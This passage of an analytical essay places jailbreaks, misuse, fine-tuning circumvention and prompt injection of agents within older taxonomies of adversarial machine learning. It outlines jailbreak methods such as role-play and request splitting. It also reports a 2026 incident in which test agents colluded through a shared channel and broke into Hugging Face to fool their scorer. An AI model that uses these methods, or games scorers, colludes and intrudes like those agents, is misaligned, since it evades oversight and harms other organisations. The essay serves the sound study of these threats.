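The comparison fits some jailbreaks better than others. Vassilev and colleagues divide manual methods into two families, one of which is "mismatched generalization". Here the attacker puts the request in a form that the safety training did not cover but that the model still understands, such as an unusual spelling or a less common language. Spammers did much the same when they misspelled words, except that a person rather than the filter had to understand the result.

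Attacks in the other family, "competing objectives", exploit a conflict within the model's training. A chatbot is trained both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, so an attacker might ask it to play a character who never refuses. A spam filter is trained only to detect spam, so it has no competing objective to exploit.

The main argument against classifying jailbreaks as evasion is that there is no correct label to check a chatbot's answer against. A spam email is still spam after the spammer adds the word "meeting" to it, so a filter that lets it through has made an error. A chatbot writes new text each time, and somebody has to decide whether that text is harmful.

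### Why success is hard to define and measure

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, the 2026 version of a 2025 paper by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, argues that this makes research on language models harder to evaluate than research on images. A test on images only has to check whether a small change to the image produces a wrong label. Early jailbreak tests searched the model's answer for certain phrases. Most researchers now ask another language model to judge whether the answer is harmful, but that definition of success is also vague.

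An invented example shows two ways that automated judges can mismeasure how often jailbreaks succeed. Suppose a chatbot refuses 40 of 100 jailbreak attempts and answers the other 60, and 20 of those answers are harmful. Many automated judges count every answer as a success, which gives a success rate of 60% when the true rate is 20%. Now suppose the developer blocks every answer that a particular model classifies as harmful, and the model detects 15 of the 20. Researchers who use the same model as their judge will find no successful attacks, although 5% of the attempts still work.

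Rando and colleagues note that someone without expertise would struggle to tell whether instructions for building a bomb would work.

There is also no natural limit on what an attacker may enter into a chatbot. A limit made sense for images, since an attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog has not fooled the classifier. Developers want a chatbot never to give certain answers, whatever the prompt, so any prompt is a fair test. Yet some prompts that "succeed" reveal nothing, such as those asking a chatbot to repeat harmful text the user has already written.

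Without a clear measure, researchers also have trouble searching for the strongest attack. Automated searches consistently found stronger attacks on image models than people did, but a 2024 study cited by Rando and colleagues found that people still did better than automated methods on language models. A defence that withstands an automated search may therefore fail against a patient user.

Some researchers think jailbreaks are easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers, because a classifier has to label guacamole as "guacamole" without giving a cat the same label, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers altogether. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a forbidden request into questions that look harmless one by one. Others say that newer models are harder to jailbreak. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but find little improvement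 in the worst case.

However, difficulty of measurement doesn't make the attacker or the route new. Spam labels also depended on people's judgement, and Gilmer and colleagues had argued in 2018 that real attackers seldom limit themselves to small changes. A jailbreak uses the method of an evasion attack, but that older class doesn't describe the harm, which is usually that the attacker obtains a text and uses it elsewhere.

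### Abuse and misuse

NIST gave that harm its own category but took time to settle on its meaning. NIST (2024) defined an abuse violation as repurposing a system's intended use to achieve the attacker's objectives. Its examples included generating hate speech and malicious code, as well as indirect injections that harm the chatbot's user, such as one that made Bing Chat deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. The same edition listed deliberately wrong summaries under both integrity and abuse. A public summary from NIST used "abuse attacks" more narrowly, to mean planting false information in a page or document that an AI system then absorbs.

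In the 2025 edition, "misuse enablement" means getting around technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. This definition excludes some harmful uses, such as writing phishing emails with a model that has no restrictions, which the 2024 definition might have counted as an attack. Vassilev and colleagues now discuss wrong summaries and fraudulent recommendations under integrity.

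This limit lets a taxonomy classify methods for getting around restrictions without deciding which uses a developer should forbid. This is possible because the methods are similar across models and kinds of misuse.

Misuse still overlaps with integrity. The 2025 edition defines an integrity violation as making a system fail its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants, which includes getting a chatbot to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. But in most integrity violations, the harm comes from an error. If a car misreads a stop sign and hits a pedestrian, a more accurate model would have prevented the accident. A chatbot's phishing email does harm because the model writes well, so a more capable chatbot is more useful to someone who has got past its restrictions.

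Reprogramming, an older class, comes close to misuse of generative AI. In a hypothetical case from Kumar and colleagues, an attacker sends image CAPTCHAs to a photo service and uses the answers to open spam accounts. The attacker is a user of the service, and the harm falls outside it. However, the attacker has to make the classifier do a job it was not built for, so a defender would look for strange inputs, whereas a request for a phishing email may look like any other request for an email.

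The case for a new category is clearest when the attacker has a copy of the model. Anyone can download a model with published weights and train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. Vassilev and colleagues call this fine-tuning circumvention. Rando and colleagues describe attempts to build models that resist it, and point out that the attacker can change both the prompt and the model.

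Someone who removes refusals from a private copy of a published model deceives no other user, and the model's developer may never find out. The attacker that Liu and colleagues described in 2017 also altered a published model, but then passed it on to victims who trusted it. No older class treats the person who runs the model as the attacker and outsiders as the victims of its correct output.

### When the output is an action

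An agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a model, carries out the action the model selects and returns the result to the model. The action might be running code, opening a web page or sending an email.

Some older systems also acted without waiting for a person. When Chung and Mok misled the signature generator Autograph, it blocked legitimate traffic. But Autograph could only block traffic, while an agent chooses from many actions, and the result of one affects the next. In a demonstration by Greshake and colleagues, an injection made a chatbot save part of the attacker's instructions in its long-term notes. A new session began normally, but the chatbot followed the instructions again when the user asked it to read the notes.

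Vassilev and colleagues treat agents as open to the same attacks as other generative systems, but with worse possible consequences. This seems right when there is an outside attacker. Someone who hijacks an agent through a web page is carrying out an indirect prompt injection, and the agent's tools increase the damage. The tools also make success easier to define than it is for a jailbreak, since researchers can check, for example, whether the agent sent an email. Rando and colleagues add that such tests need realistic simulated tools, which take a lot of work to build.

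### An intrusion with no outside attacker

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they have to exploit software flaws. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

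About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass without solving their tasks. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was outside those tasks.

The investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They relied on AI tools, which they described as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their account of the agents' purpose is therefore less certain than the fact that the agents communicated. The agents were already working on hacking tasks, so the incident is weaker evidence about agents that do office work.

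The 2019 list by Kumar and colleagues already included reward hacking. Tampering with an evaluation was not new either. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) mentions a system that deleted the file containing the output it was supposed to match.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. One exploits flawed scoring rules, which developers have to fix by changing what they reward, and the other exploits gaps in the environment, which developers have to close. The ExploitGym agents had both a strong incentive to fool the scorer and a shared software repository through which they could communicate.

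The reward-hacking entry doesn't cover the harm to another company. The side-effects entry covers damage to a system's surroundings, but a defender who had read both entries would hardly have expected hundreds of agents to cooperate in an intrusion. Kumar and colleagues recorded whether a failure breaks access rules, but only for failures that an attacker causes. For Hugging Face this was an ordinary intrusion, while for OpenAI it was a failure with no attacker, which the NIST taxonomy excludes.

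Strictly, the test of novelty applies only to incidents that have an attacker. If the system itself does what an attacker would otherwise do, no older class of attack fits, even though the cause was already known. The table compares all the candidate categories with their closest predecessors.

| Candidate | Nearest ancestor | What the ancestor fails to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Physical adversarial examples and reprogramming; in ordinary security, code injection and the confused deputy | The machine-learning classes omit planted text that commands a model to use its victim's access. Code injection assumes that engineers can separate commands from data |
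| Jailbreak | Evasion | An answer with no agreed correct label, which the attacker can use elsewhere |
| Misuse | Reprogramming | Harm from a model that does its normal job well, and an attacker who may run a private copy |
| Agent hijacked by an attacker | Indirect prompt injection | Very little, except that one action can affect many later ones |
| Harmful agent action with no outside attacker | Reward hacking and side effects | Agents that cooperate to break into another organisation's systems |
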